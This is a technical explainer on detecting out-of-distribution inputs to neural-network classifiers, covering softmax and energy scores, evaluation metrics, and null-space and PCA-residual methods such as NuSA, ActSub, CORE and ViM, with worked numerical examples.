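# Detecting unfamiliar inputs from what a neural network discards or fails to reconstruct

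## What an unfamiliar input is and how a classifier handles it

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of telling when an input to a machine-learning model comes from a different source than the model's training data. It matters because most classifiers choose from a fixed list of answers. A neural network trained only on photographs of cats and dogs will label a photograph of an aeroplane "cat" or "dog", sometimes with high probability. Statisticians have long studied related problems under names such as outlier detection and anomaly detection. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the present name to Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). Some detection methods use what a network discards on the way to its answer, fails to reconstruct or does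 not predict.

### A confident mistake about artificial life

In *Can AI Detect Life?*, Gupta and Adami (2026) asked whether a classifier could mistake lifeless material for life, for example on a space mission that uses machine learning to sort samples. Real alien samples do not exist, so they used Avida, a software world in which short computer programs copy themselves and mutate. Each program is a string of instructions drawn from a set of 26. An earlier exhaustive search had found that exactly 36,171 of the roughly 5.4 trillion strings of length nine replicate. Gupta and Adami therefore knew the right answer for every possible input, which is almost never the case with photographs or molecules.

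They trained a small network on most of the replicators and an equal number of randomly chosen non-replicators. It made two errors on 7,236 strings held back for testing, an accuracy of 99.97%. To find more errors, they started from a random string, or from one instruction repeated nine times, and repeatedly changed a single instruction. After each change they queried the network for the probability that the new string replicates, and kept the change only if the probability had risen. They did this 1,560 times. The average probability was near 80% after 50 queries, and every run had reached 100% by 150 queries. None of the resulting strings replicates. Many of the queries led to rejected changes, and Adami told Space.com, in *Should we trust AI in the search for alien life?*, that about 15 changes are enough.

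When Gupta and Adami accepted every change, whatever its effect on the probability, the highest probability in a run averaged only 19% to 29%. The experiment therefore shows that confident errors exist and are easy to find with a guided search, but not that random strings often produce them. Some other designs share the weakness. Logistic regression and a small transformer also reached 100%, though a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) reached only 41% or 75%, depending on the starting strings. Applying the result to real missions is more speculative, because their instruments would deliver chemical spectra rather than instruction strings, and Smith (2026), in *It's disturbingly easy to trick AI into seeing aliens*, reports that a test on real-world data is still to come.

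Image classifiers can also be highly confident about unfamiliar inputs. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) presented mostly unrecognisable images that networks classified with 99.99% confidence. *SPOOF* (2025), earlier work from Gupta and Adami's group, generated fooling images with only a black canvas and a greedy search that changed a few pixels at a time.

### From features to probabilities

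To see where such confidence comes from, follow one photograph through an image classifier. Layer after layer transforms the pixel values until, just before the end, the network has reduced them to a list of N numbers, the feature vector x. The final layer then computes a raw score for each class, its logit. In the notation of Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, a classifier with C classes computes

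l = Wᵀx + b

where W has one column per class and b holds one constant per class. The logit of class i is the inner product of x with column i of W, plus the constant. It is large when the features point in the direction that training has tied to that class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(lᵢ) / [exp(l₁) + exp(l₂) + … + exp(l_C)]

The class with the largest probability is the prediction, and that probability is the confidence.

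The softmax denominator sums only over the known classes, so their probabilities always add up to 1 and no output represents "none of these". A lower logit for "dog" raises the probability of "cat". Confidence cannot fall below 1/C, and even at that minimum, the output indicates a tie between known classes, which a blurred animal halfway between a cat and a dog would also produce.

Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. Suppose a photograph of a cat gives logits of 14 for "cat" and 10 for "dog", while an aeroplane gives 4 and 0. Softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, which is 4 in both cases, so both photographs get a "cat" probability of 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 98.2%. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that training rewards a network only for features that separate its classes from each other.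 If pointed shapes separate cats from dogs, an aeroplane's pointed wings may count as evidence for "cat". Wang and colleagues mention a model that confidently classified a crab as "clapping", though its training data contained nothing related to crabs.

An obvious fix is to add a class for everything else. Caleb Scharf of NASA's Ames Research Center, who co-leads a project on AI tools for life detection, suggested something similar in reply to Gupta and Adami, proposing that the algorithm allow for unknown categories. But the extra class needs training examples, which are hard to choose because one must guess in advance what the unfamiliar inputs will look like. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to separate keyboards from porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples for the extra class. The extra class caught bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice,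 which are closer to porcupines.

### What counts as out of distribution

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. A source here is a joint probability distribution over inputs X and labels Y. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, gives a stricter definition, in which one distribution is OOD relative to another if arbitrarily close to all of its probability lies in regions where the other has practically none. A photograph of a car is OOD for a data set of animals, because the pair "this picture, labelled car" never occurs there, but it is ordinary for a traffic camera. Being OOD is therefore a relation between two sources, and a detector has to infer it from a single input without knowing where that input came from.

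Sources can differ by a covariate shift, a semantic shift, or both. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines a covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X), while the rule that links inputs to labels, P(Y|X), stays the same. The classes are familiar but look different. In a semantic shift, the labels themselves change, typically because new classes appear. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent. For example, a system trained on daytime images without bicycles faces a covariate shift at night, a semantic shift when a bicycle appears, and both when a bicycle appears at night.

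In most of the literature, OOD detection means detecting semantic shift. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) explain in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* that engineers usually want a classifier to cope with new lighting or a new camera, and that only a new class leaves it without a correct answer. Zhang and colleagues accordingly count a blurry image of a dog as ID, because "dog" is still the right label. In some medical uses, however, the system should refuse any input that departs from its training conditions. The strings that Gupta and Adami's network misclassified are an example of covariate shift. Their correct label, "non-replicator", was one of the network's two classes, and the rules of replication had not changed. Only the source of the strings had changed, from random sampling to a directed search.

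Researchers also sort OOD inputs by how closely they resemble the training classes. For a classifier of dog breeds, a wolf is near-OOD and a page of handwriting is far-OOD. The boundary is imprecise. *OpenOOD* (2022) put data sets with only a semantic shift in the near group and those that also have an obvious covariate shift in the far group. For ImageNet, a standard photograph collection with 1,000 varied classes, Zhang and colleagues could not separate near from far by meaning, so they sorted data sets by how difficult they were for existing detectors. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) replaces the two groups with graded levels of distance from the training classes, which seems more accurate.

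### Unfamiliar, wrong and merely rare

OOD inputs are often confused with misclassified or rare ID inputs. For the cat-and-dog classifier, an aeroplane is an OOD input, and neither label is right. An ordinary photograph of a dog that the network labels "cat" is a misclassified ID input, because it comes from a familiar source but gets the wrong label. A hairless cat, of a breed that makes up a tiny share of the training photographs, is a rare ID input. The network may label it correctly, and flagging it as OOD would be a false alarm. Li, Lu and colleagues also note that an input from a thinly populated region of the training distribution need not indicate any shift.

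Hendrycks and Gimpel treated detecting errors and detecting OOD inputs as two problems, though they tried one score on both. Later results suggest that a network can be better at one and worse at the other. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, trained the same network in two ways on small photographs in 100 classes. One version was better at rejecting handwritten digits, which are OOD for that network, but worse at giving low confidence to its own mistakes. The paper therefore proposes two scores, each with its own threshold, one for judging whether the input is familiar and the other for judging whether to trust the label. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) also cites several studies in which methods tuned for OOD inputs did poorly at finding wrong answers.

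### Scores and thresholds

A detector computes a score s(x) for each input and flags the input if s(x) exceeds a threshold τ. In this report, a higher score means the input is more likely OOD, though some papers use the opposite sign. One can set τ without OOD examples by choosing the value that leaves, say, 95% of held-out ID inputs unflagged.

The simplest score comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel, who took the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is just the confidence. Turned round so that higher means more suspicious, it is

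s_MSP(x) = 1 − maxᵢ pᵢ

The researchers knew that raw confidence scores can be misleading. Their classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. They instead relied on how inputs ranked by confidence, expecting genuine digits to usually score higher than noise.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed to go back one step, to the logits. Their energy score is

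E(x) = −log [exp(l₁) + exp(l₂) + … + exp(l_C)]

The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a smooth approximation of the maximum, so E(x) is roughly the largest logit with its sign reversed. In the made-up example above, the cat has an energy of −14.02 and the aeroplane −4.02, although softmax gave both 98.2%. Liu and colleagues show the same pattern in a real pair of images. A familiar image and a photographed house number have confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. The logarithm of the confidence equals E(x) plus the largest logit. Familiar inputs tend to have lower energy and a higher largest logit, so the two differences offset each other in the sum.

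Both scores start from the logits. A third common score uses the feature vector itself and measures how far it lies from the training data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector μ_c of each class c and a single covariance matrix Σ, which records how the training features vary around their class means. The squared Mahalanobis distance to class c is

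d²(x, c) = (x − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_c)

and the detector score is the smallest of these over all classes. Intuitively, the distance counts a departure as large when it runs in a direction in which the training data hardly vary.

### How to tell whether a score works

Two measures are the most widely used. The first is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a random OOD input gets a higher detector score than a random ID input. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. Suppose three ID inputs score 1, 3 and 6, and three OOD inputs score 4, 7 and 9. The OOD score of 4 is higher than 1 and 3 but not 6, while 7 and 9 are higher than all three ID scores. The OOD input scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is about 89%.

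FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as familiar when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. With only three ID inputs, the threshold has to accept all of them, so it sits at 6. The OOD input with a score of 4 then slips through, and the rate is one in three. Now raise the highest ID score from 6 to 8, as a hairless cat might. AUROC falls moderately, to seven in nine, but FPR95 doubles to two in three. A few odd but legitimate inputs can thus spoil a detector in practice while its AUROC still looks respectable. (Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positive class, so a false positive in their benchmark is a familiar input that the detector wrongly flags.)

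One measure can also improve much more than the other. For a classifier of small photographs in ten classes, Liu and colleagues found that scoring inputs by energy instead of confidence cut the average FPR95 from 51% to 33% but raised AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%. Hendrycks and Gimpel's score separated real digits from the noise that received 91% confidence with an AUROC of 90%, because the digits received even higher confidence.

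Zhang and colleagues tested all three scores on standard networks and averaged the AUROC over several OOD data sets in each group. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes.

| Detector score | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
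| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |

The energy score helps detect far-OOD inputs but not near-OOD ones. The Mahalanobis distance uses the whole feature vector, yet it performs close to chance on near-OOD images for ImageNet, so using more information doesn't guarantee a better score.

Scores computed from the logits have a limit that no choice of threshold removes. Li, Lu and colleagues tested these scores, including energy, on 14 ImageNet models and found an average FPR95 above 60%. When they restricted the ID side to photographs for which human annotators had accepted several labels, AUROC fell to around 60%, so the scores barely separated images that fit several known classes from unfamiliar ones. Wang and colleagues point to the information lost between the features and the softmax probabilities. The final layer usually compresses a long feature vector into fewer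 logits, and softmax then discards their overall level. Researchers have looked for better evidence in three other signals: the part of the features that the classifier ignores, the part of an input or activation that a model cannot reconstruct from a compressed code, and the part that differs from a model's learned prediction.

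## The part of the features that the classifier ignores

Two very different feature vectors can produce exactly the same logits. Let n be a vector for which Wᵀn = 0, meaning that its inner product with every class's column of weights is zero. Adding n to a feature vector x gives

Wᵀ(x + n) + b = Wᵀx + Wᵀn + b = Wᵀx + b

x + n and x have the same logits, and therefore the same probabilities, confidence and energy. No score computed from the logits can distinguish them. This also holds for any multiple of n, so the features can move arbitrarily far in that direction without changing the output. The vectors that can be added to the features without changing the logits form the null space of the final layer.

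Many image classifiers have a large null space. The condition Wᵀn = 0 is a system of C equations, one per class, in N unknowns, one per feature. When there are more features than classes, at least N − C independent directions satisfy all the equations. ResNet-50, a common image network, computes 2,048 features and has 1,000 logits for ImageNet, so at least 1,048 independent directions change no logit.

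A made-up classifier with four features and two classes shows the effect. Its first logit is feature 1 and its second is feature 2, so it ignores features 3 and 4. A familiar input has the features (4, 0, 0.2, 0) and an unfamiliar one has (4, 0, 5, 0). Both get logits of 4 and 0, a confidence of 0.98 and an energy of −4.02, although the third feature is 25 times as large in the unfamiliar one.

Cook, Zare and Gader (2020), in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, did the same to a picture. They added noise from a network's null space until a person would have rejected the picture as corrupted. The network still gave it the same label as the original, with the same confidence. In adversarial examples, by contrast, a change too small to see usually produces a large change in the output.

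Any layer with fewer outputs than inputs has its own null space. At the first layer, one can add null-space noise directly to the pixels. Deeper layers need more care than Cook and colleagues take in their derivation, because nonlinear functions separate them from the pixels. Adding a pattern to the pixels does not just add that pattern's own activations to a deeper layer's input, so the total change in that input has to lie in the layer's null space.

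The corrupted picture was built to fit one network, and ordinary unfamiliar images need not differ from familiar ones in the null space. Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give a reason to expect that they do. Training can make unfamiliar inputs look familiar in the directions that separate the known classes, but it does not directly change the null-space part of the features. They argue that the network still behaves in the null space much like one with random weights, which responds to the content of an image without sorting it into the known classes. This argument is plausible but not strict, because the earlier layers produce both parts of the features, and changing those layers to improve the logits can also alter the null-space part.

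### From the novelty filter to Null Space Analysis

The idea of keeping only what a system cannot account for is much older than deep learning. Kassab and Alexandre (2008), in *Incremental data-driven learning of a novelty detection model for one-class classification*, credit the first "novelty filter" to Kohonen and Oja (1976), in *Fast adaptive formation of orthogonalizing filters and associative memory in recurrent networks*. The filter stores a set of patterns and passes on only the part of a new pattern that is orthogonal to all of them. Kohonen and Oja built it from neuron-like units that feed their outputs back to one another. When two units are active together, the connection between them becomes more inhibitory, so the filter's output gradually fades if the same pattern stays at the input.

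Kassab and Alexandre describe a faster way to compute the same result. The filter is a matrix Φ that starts as the identity matrix and so lets everything through. To store a pattern x, one computes its novel part x̃ = Φx and, unless that part is zero, updates the filter:

Φ_new = Φ − x̃x̃ᵀ / ‖x̃‖²

Each update removes one direction from what the filter passes on. The ratio ‖Φx‖/‖x‖ measures how novel an input is, from 0 for a combination of stored patterns to 1 for an input orthogonal to all of them. For example, a filter that has stored (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) reduces the unfamiliar input (4, 0, 5, 0) to (0, 0, 5, 0), a ratio of 0.78. Once the filter has stored as many independent patterns as there are dimensions, it outputs zero for every input, so every input counts as familiar.

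Null Space Analysis (NuSA), the method of Cook and colleagues, replaces the stored patterns with the classifier's own weights. Provided that the columns of W are independent, the matrix

P = W(WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ

projects a feature vector onto the space that those columns span, which is the part the final layer uses. NuSA compares the length of this projection with the length of the whole vector:

r(x) = ‖Px‖ / ‖x‖

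A low r(x) means that much of the feature vector lies in the null space, so the detector score is 1 − r(x). In the four-feature example, r(x) is 4/√16.04 = 0.999 for the familiar input and 4/√41 = 0.62 for the unfamiliar one. Any threshold on r(x) between those values separates the two inputs, which no logit-based score can do. Wang and colleagues express the same quantity as the angle between the feature vector and the space spanned by the weights, which is about 3 degrees for the familiar input and 51 degrees for the unfamiliar one.

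The share also avoids a weakness of confidence, which can be low for familiar inputs that are hard to classify. An input with features (1, 1, 0.2, 0) fits both classes equally well, so its confidence is only 0.5, but its share is 0.99 and NuSA would accept it as familiar. But NuSA would also accept an unfamiliar input such as (4, 0, 0, 0.2), because the null-space part is too short to lower the share much.

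Cook and colleagues did not apply the score to a finished network. They added a term to the training loss:

total loss = classification loss + λ Σ ‖Pₗxₗ‖ / ‖xₗ‖

The sum runs over the fully connected layers l, where xₗ is the input to a layer and Pₗ is the projection for its weights. Cook and colleagues set λ, the weight of the added term, to 0.1. Because training minimises the total, the added term pushes the features of training inputs into the null space, while the classification loss preserves what the network needs to separate the classes. They describe the aim as pushing everything into the null space except the known classes. But the added term partly works against the test, which treats a low share as a sign of an outlier, because it lowers the share for familiar inputs too. The method can work only if the classification loss keeps the share higher for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar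 ones.

The experiments used CIFAR-10. A large network, WideResNet, turned each photograph into 64 features. A small network with 32 hidden units then learned to classify two to nine of the ten classes, and the remaining classes served as outliers. Accuracy was nearly the same with and without the added term. The detection tests mainly used five known and five unknown classes, with results averaged over all 252 ways of splitting the ten. NuSA did better than several dedicated outlier detectors but worse than three others, which are based on the distance to nearby training points, the local density of points and the angles between points.

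The number of splits makes these results look more informative about real deployment than they are, because WideResNet had trained on all ten classes and its features already separated the "unknown" classes from the known ones. Cook and colleagues also tested how the added term affects accuracy but not how it affects detection, so the comparison doesn't show how much the term helps. In one split that they examined closely, NuSA's average scores for known and unknown classes were further apart than those of the best competitors, but its scores were so spread out that the two groups overlapped more.

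Wang and colleagues found that on ImageNet, a score based on directions defined by the training data instead of the weights beat NuSA on both OOD data sets they tried.

### When the null space is empty

NuSA has nothing to measure if the final layer uses every direction. Whether it does so depends mostly on how many classes and features the network has. The table applies the N − C count to five networks, using feature sizes from *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026). The first three are convolutional networks, and the last two are transformers.

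| Network | Classes | Features | Minimum dimension of the null space |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 100 | 512 | 412 |
| WideResNet-40-2 | 100 | 640 | 540 |
| ResNet-50 | 1,000 | 2,048 | 1,048 |
| Swin-B | 1,000 | 1,024 | 24 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1,000 | 768 | 0 |

For ViT-B/16, the condition Wᵀn = 0 is a set of 1,000 equations in 768 unknowns. Unless many of the equations are redundant, the only solution is n = 0. Every feature vector then lies in the space that the weights span, so its share is 1 whether it comes from a familiar photograph or from noise. The formula for P also fails, because WᵀW has no inverse. Swin-B avoids this problem, but it may have as few as 24 unused directions out of 1,024.

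When the null space is empty, one could recover all 768 features exactly from the 1,000 logits. Confidence and energy still discard much of this information, because each reduces the logits to a single number. A feature direction can also affect the logits so weakly that the classifier almost ignores it.

For example, if we add two classes to the four-feature classifier, with logits of 0.01 times feature 3 and 0.01 times feature 4, the null space becomes empty and both example inputs have a share of 1. But raising feature 3 from 0.2 to 5 changes one logit by less than 0.05, and both inputs still get a confidence of about 0.95. NuSA can no longer detect the unfamiliar input, and logit-based scores are barely better at detecting it than before.

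### Sorting directions by how strongly the classifier uses them

Zöngür and colleagues deal with this by ranking directions instead of asking whether their effect is exactly zero. Their method, ActSub, uses the singular value decomposition, which writes the weight matrix as

Wᵀ = UΣVᵀ

The columns of V are perpendicular directions in feature space. Each has a singular value, listed in Σ, which is how far the logits move when the features move one unit in that direction. In the enlarged example, the singular values are 1, 1, 0.01 and 0.01. Directions in the null space, if there are any, have a singular value of 0.

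ActSub sorts the directions from strongest to weakest and cuts the list after the first k. The projection of the features onto the first k directions is the "decisive" part, and the rest is the "insignificant" part. The method picks k to make the average lengths of the two parts on the training data as close as possible, so it needs no OOD examples for this choice. With a cut after the second direction, the input (4, 0, 5, 0) splits into a decisive part (4, 0, 0, 0) and an insignificant part (0, 0, 5, 0), even though the null space is empty.

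Suppose p is a direction that raises all logits by the same amount. Such a shift doesn't change the softmax output, so making the final layer sensitive to p would do little to reduce the training loss. Zöngür and colleagues found that, for many networks, p almost coincides with the weakest direction outside the null space. In the original two-class example, p is (1, 1, 0, 0).

The method then scores the two parts separately. For the insignificant part, it looks up the most similar insignificant parts in a random tenth of the training data and averages their cosine similarity to the input's. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) With ā for that average, the familiarity of the insignificant part is

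S_ins = −log(1 − ā)

For the decisive part, ActSub uses activation shaping, a family of methods that prune or rescale individual features before computing the energy. Insignificant directions can disturb these methods. If one keeps only the largest feature, (4, 0, 0.2, 0) retains feature 1, but (4, 0, 5, 0) retains feature 3, even though the two-class classifier gave them identical logits. Removing the insignificant part first prevents that. With S_dec for the negative energy of the shaped decisive part, the detector score is

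s_ActSub = −(S_ins)^γ · S_dec

where γ is an exponent tuned on validation data.

Zöngür and colleagues tested each ingredient on ResNet-50 with ImageNet as the ID data. The table gives AUROC averaged over the near-OOD and far-OOD data sets of the OpenOOD benchmark.

| Evidence used | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of the whole feature vector | 71.8% | 87.8% |
| Cosine similarity of the decisive part | 70.2% | 76.3% |
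| Cosine similarity of the null-space part | 66.4% | 92.2% |
| Cosine similarity of the insignificant part | 67.5% | 92.7% |
| Energy of the shaped decisive part | 84.9% | 93.6% |
| ActSub (the two preceding rows combined) | 84.2% | 97.0% |

The features that the classifier hardly uses are much better than the decisive ones at revealing far-OOD inputs. For near-OOD inputs they detect worse than any other score in the table, and adding them to the shaped energy slightly lowers its AUROC. The reason may be that an unfamiliar breed of dog resembles the known breeds even in features that don't distinguish them. ActSub still beats SCALE, the shaping method it uses, which alone reaches an AUROC of 81.4% on near-OOD inputs and 96.5% on far-OOD inputs, but the near-OOD gain comes from cleaning up the decisive part of the features.

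Using the larger insignificant part instead of the null space added only about one point on near-OOD data and half a point on far-OOD data. ResNet-50 has a large null space, so this comparison is weak evidence about networks that have none. The strength of the signal also varies between networks. On MobileNetV2, a smaller network with 1,280 features, the insignificant part alone averaged 76.2% over four OOD data sets, against 84.9% for the ordinary energy score, though it reached 96.4% on close-up photographs of textures.

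Zöngür and colleagues also tried the directions in which the training features vary least. With the same cosine score, these reached 71.6% on far-OOD inputs, well below the null space. This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding in favour of data-defined directions, but that earlier comparison depended on the length of the leftover part, whereas ActSub compares its direction with training examples.

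ActSub needs a store of training features, which a hospital, for example, may be unable to share. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the same decomposition but need only the weights. Their method, ClaFR, keeps the strongest directions until their singular values add up to about 90% of the total. It then rebuilds the feature vector from those directions alone. If the columns of V_m are the directions it keeps, the reconstruction error is

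e(x) = ‖x − V_mV_mᵀx‖ = √(‖x‖² − ‖V_mᵀx‖²)

The procedure first scales each feature vector to length 1. The error then depends only on the length of the projection, ‖V_mᵀx‖, which takes less computation and gives the same ranking. Without the scaling, a long feature vector could pass as familiar even if most of it lay outside the chosen directions. This length is NuSA's share with the weakest directions left out, so it also works when the null space is empty. In the enlarged four-feature example, ClaFR would keep the first two directions, and the errors would be 0.05 for the familiar input and 0.78 for the unfamiliar one.

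On ImageNet, ClaFR had a higher AUROC than energy on all five OOD data sets, for both ResNet-50 and MobileNet. With ResNet-50, the gain ranged from about one point on photographs of plants and animals to eight on ImageNet-O, a set chosen to be difficult, where ClaFR's AUROC was 78.4%. Results changed little when the method kept from 80% to 95% of the singular-value total. ClaFR took about 0.012 milliseconds per image, compared with 8.26 for a search through stored training features. The ResNet-50 in these tests was trained with an extra objective that draws images of the same class together, so its results are not directly comparable with ActSub's.

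### Removing only the predicted class's direction

CORE, the method of Yang and colleagues, avoids the problem of an empty null space in a different way. It considers only the class that the network has predicted. Let w be that class's column of weights. CORE splits the feature vector into a part along w and a residual perpendicular to it:

x∥ = (x·w / ‖w‖²) w

x⊥ = x − x∥

The predicted class's logit depends only on x∥. The residual has N − 1 dimensions regardless of the number of classes, so for a ViT-B/16 with 1,000 classes it still has 767.

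The useful property of this residual is its direction. Yang and colleagues found that the residuals of images from one class tend to point the same way. Photographs of one breed of dog presumably share many features that the network does not need in order to name the breed. An unfamiliar image can match the breed along w, and so get a high logit, without sharing those other features. To use this, CORE averages the residuals of training images in each class c and scales the result to length 1, which gives a typical direction μ_c. For a new input with predicted class ŷ, it computes the cosine similarity

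m(x) = x⊥·μ_ŷ / ‖x⊥‖

Yang and colleagues call this the membership score. A low value suggests that the input does not belong to the predicted class. CORE combines it with the energy E(x), after rescaling both to a common range. If z(·) means subtracting a score's average on the training data and dividing by its standard deviation, the detector score is

s_CORE(x) = z(E(x)) − z(m(x))

About 13 training images per class were enough to estimate the directions for ImageNet. Using all the training images instead changed CORE's AUROC by at most 0.8 points.

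The membership score ignores the residual's length, so it catches different inputs than NuSA does. The two-class example shows this if we assume that the typical residual for class 1 points along feature 3. The input (4, 0, 0, 0.2), which NuSA accepted, has a membership score of 0 because its residual points along feature 4, so CORE can flag it. The input (4, 0, 5, 0), which NuSA caught, has the maximum membership score of 1 because its residual points along feature 3, although it is far too long. Its energy is also normal, so CORE misses it.

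Yang and colleagues tested the two halves of the score separately and together. Each figure is an AUROC averaged over eight OOD data sets.

| Network and ID data | Energy alone | Residual alone | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 75.3% | 82.1% |
| WideResNet-40-2, CIFAR-100 | 77.2% | 76.3% | 80.8% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 82.0% | 84.3% | 86.7% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 79.3% | 82.3% | 84.3% |
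| Swin-B, ImageNet | 84.0% | 88.2% | 90.7% |
| Average | 80.6% | 81.3% | 84.9% |

Energy and the residual have almost equal averages, but the residual is worse than energy on both CIFAR-100 networks (CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs in 100 classes) and better on all three ImageNet networks. Yang and colleagues attribute this difference to the shorter feature vectors of the CIFAR networks, which make the residual noisier. Combining energy and the residual works better than using either alone in every row, including the one for ViT-B/16, where NuSA has nothing to measure. The residual's direction also separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs more clearly in transformers than in convolutional networks. The average membership score of ID images exceeded that of OOD images by 0.27 for ViT-B/16 and 0.33 for Swin-B, but by less than 0.1 for the three convolutional networks.

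Yang and colleagues describe the residual as everything the classifier discards, which is true only relative to the predicted class. The logit of any other class c is, apart from its constant,

w_c·x = w_c·x∥ + w_c·x⊥

and the last term is usually not zero. In the two-class example, the input (4, 3, 0.2, 0) belongs to class 1 and leaves a residual of (0, 3, 0.2, 0), which contains all the evidence for class 2. If the null space is empty, every nonzero residual changes at least one logit. The membership signal is therefore not invisible to logit-based scores, as the paper puts it. Energy depends on the residual too, but adds up its effects on all the classes and so loses its direction.

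This also weakens Yang and colleagues' explanation of why the combination works, which is that the two scores fail on different inputs because they come from perpendicular parts of the features. They acknowledge "cross-talk" with the other classes' weights but expect it to be limited in well-trained networks. However, energy draws on both parts, and even scores from perpendicular parts can rise and fall together across a set of images. Their better evidence is the correlation they measured between the two scores on ID images, which was below 0.1 for ResNet-18 and both transformers, 0.32 for ResNet-50 and 0.49 for WideResNet-40-2.

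CORE does worst on classes that closely resemble the known ones. With ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, it separated CIFAR-10 images from familiar ones with an AUROC of 77.4%, compared with 79.2% for energy alone. Yang and colleagues explain that the residuals of such similar classes point in much the same directions as those of the known classes. But on ImageNet-O, CORE raised the AUROC of ResNet-50 from 75.0% to 92.9%.

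## The part of the features outside the training data's main directions

A classifier's weights show which directions in feature space it uses, but not which ones its training data occupy. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features* (Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo, 2020) examined a ResNet-18 with 512 features. The features of the CIFAR-10 training photographs occupied only 85 dimensions, and 29 directions accounted for 99.5% of their variation. If an unfamiliar photograph produces features outside those few directions, a detector can measure how far outside they lie.

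To find the main directions, one stacks the training feature vectors as the rows of a matrix X and computes the eigenvectors of XᵀX. These are N perpendicular directions. The eigenvalue of each is the sum of the squared training features along it, so a large eigenvalue marks a direction in which the training features extend far. The D directions with the largest eigenvalues span the principal subspace. If the columns of R are the other N − D directions, the part of a feature vector x outside the principal subspace is RRᵀx, and the detector score is its length:

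s_res(x) = ‖RRᵀx‖ = ‖Rᵀx‖

This quantity, the principal residual, comes from principal component analysis (PCA), which usually subtracts the average training vector first.

Engineers monitored factories this way decades before anyone applied the method to neural networks. Jackson and Mudholkar (1979), in *Control Procedures for Residuals Associated with Principal Component Analysis*, proposed one test for a single observation and another for a group. Both examine the residual, which is the part of an observation left over after predicting it from only some of the principal components. They assume that the user knows how the measurements normally vary together, which is reasonable in much of quality control. Process engineers call the squared length of the residual the Q-statistic and raise an alarm when it exceeds a control limit. If a boiler's temperature and pressure normally rise together,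 a high temperature with a low pressure leaves a large residual, even if each reading is ordinary on its own.

The principal residual differs from the null-space part of the features because the principal subspace depends on how the training data vary, whereas the null space depends only on the classifier's weights. In the earlier classifier with four features and two classes, the null space consists of features 3 and 4. Suppose the training features vary widely along features 1, 2 and 3 but very little along feature 4. With D = 3, only feature 4 lies outside the principal subspace. The input (4, 0, 5, 0), which NuSA flagged, then has no residual, because large values of feature 3 are normal in this training data. The input (4, 0, 0, 1) has a residual of 1. NuSA ranks the two inputs in the opposite order, giving the first an angle of 51 degrees and the second 14 degrees.

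A network can have a principal residual even when its null space is empty. For ViT-B/16, one can use D = 512 main directions and measure the part of the features that lies in the other 256.

### ViM: the residual as an extra class

The residual does not depend on which class an input resembles, so Wang and colleagues combined it with the logits in ViM (virtual-logit matching). ViM adds a class to the classifier, meaning roughly "none of these", and computes its logit from the residual. Unlike an ordinary extra class, this class needs no examples of unfamiliar inputs.

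The method first moves the origin of the feature space so that the constants b drop out of the logits. The new origin is

o = −(Wᵀ)⁺b

where (Wᵀ)⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which gives the best available solution when a matrix has no exact inverse. Measured from this point, the logits are l = Wᵀ(x − o). This is exact for a network with at least as many features as classes, provided that the columns of W are independent, and usually an approximation for one with fewer features. From here on, x stands for the shifted vector x − o.

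The next step is the eigendecomposition

XᵀX = QΛQ⁻¹

with the eigenvalues in Λ in decreasing order. The first D columns of Q span the principal subspace and the rest form R. Wang and colleagues estimated these directions from 200,000 random training images. They set D to 1,000 for networks with more than 1,500 features and to 512 for the others. (ResNet-18 has only 512 features, so there this default would leave no residual at all.) Results changed little over a wide range of D.

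A residual length and a logit are on different scales, and softmax is very sensitive to scale. ViM therefore multiplies the residual by a constant:

α = (average largest logit) / (average residual length)

with both averages taken over training images. The virtual logit is

l₀ = α‖Rᵀx‖

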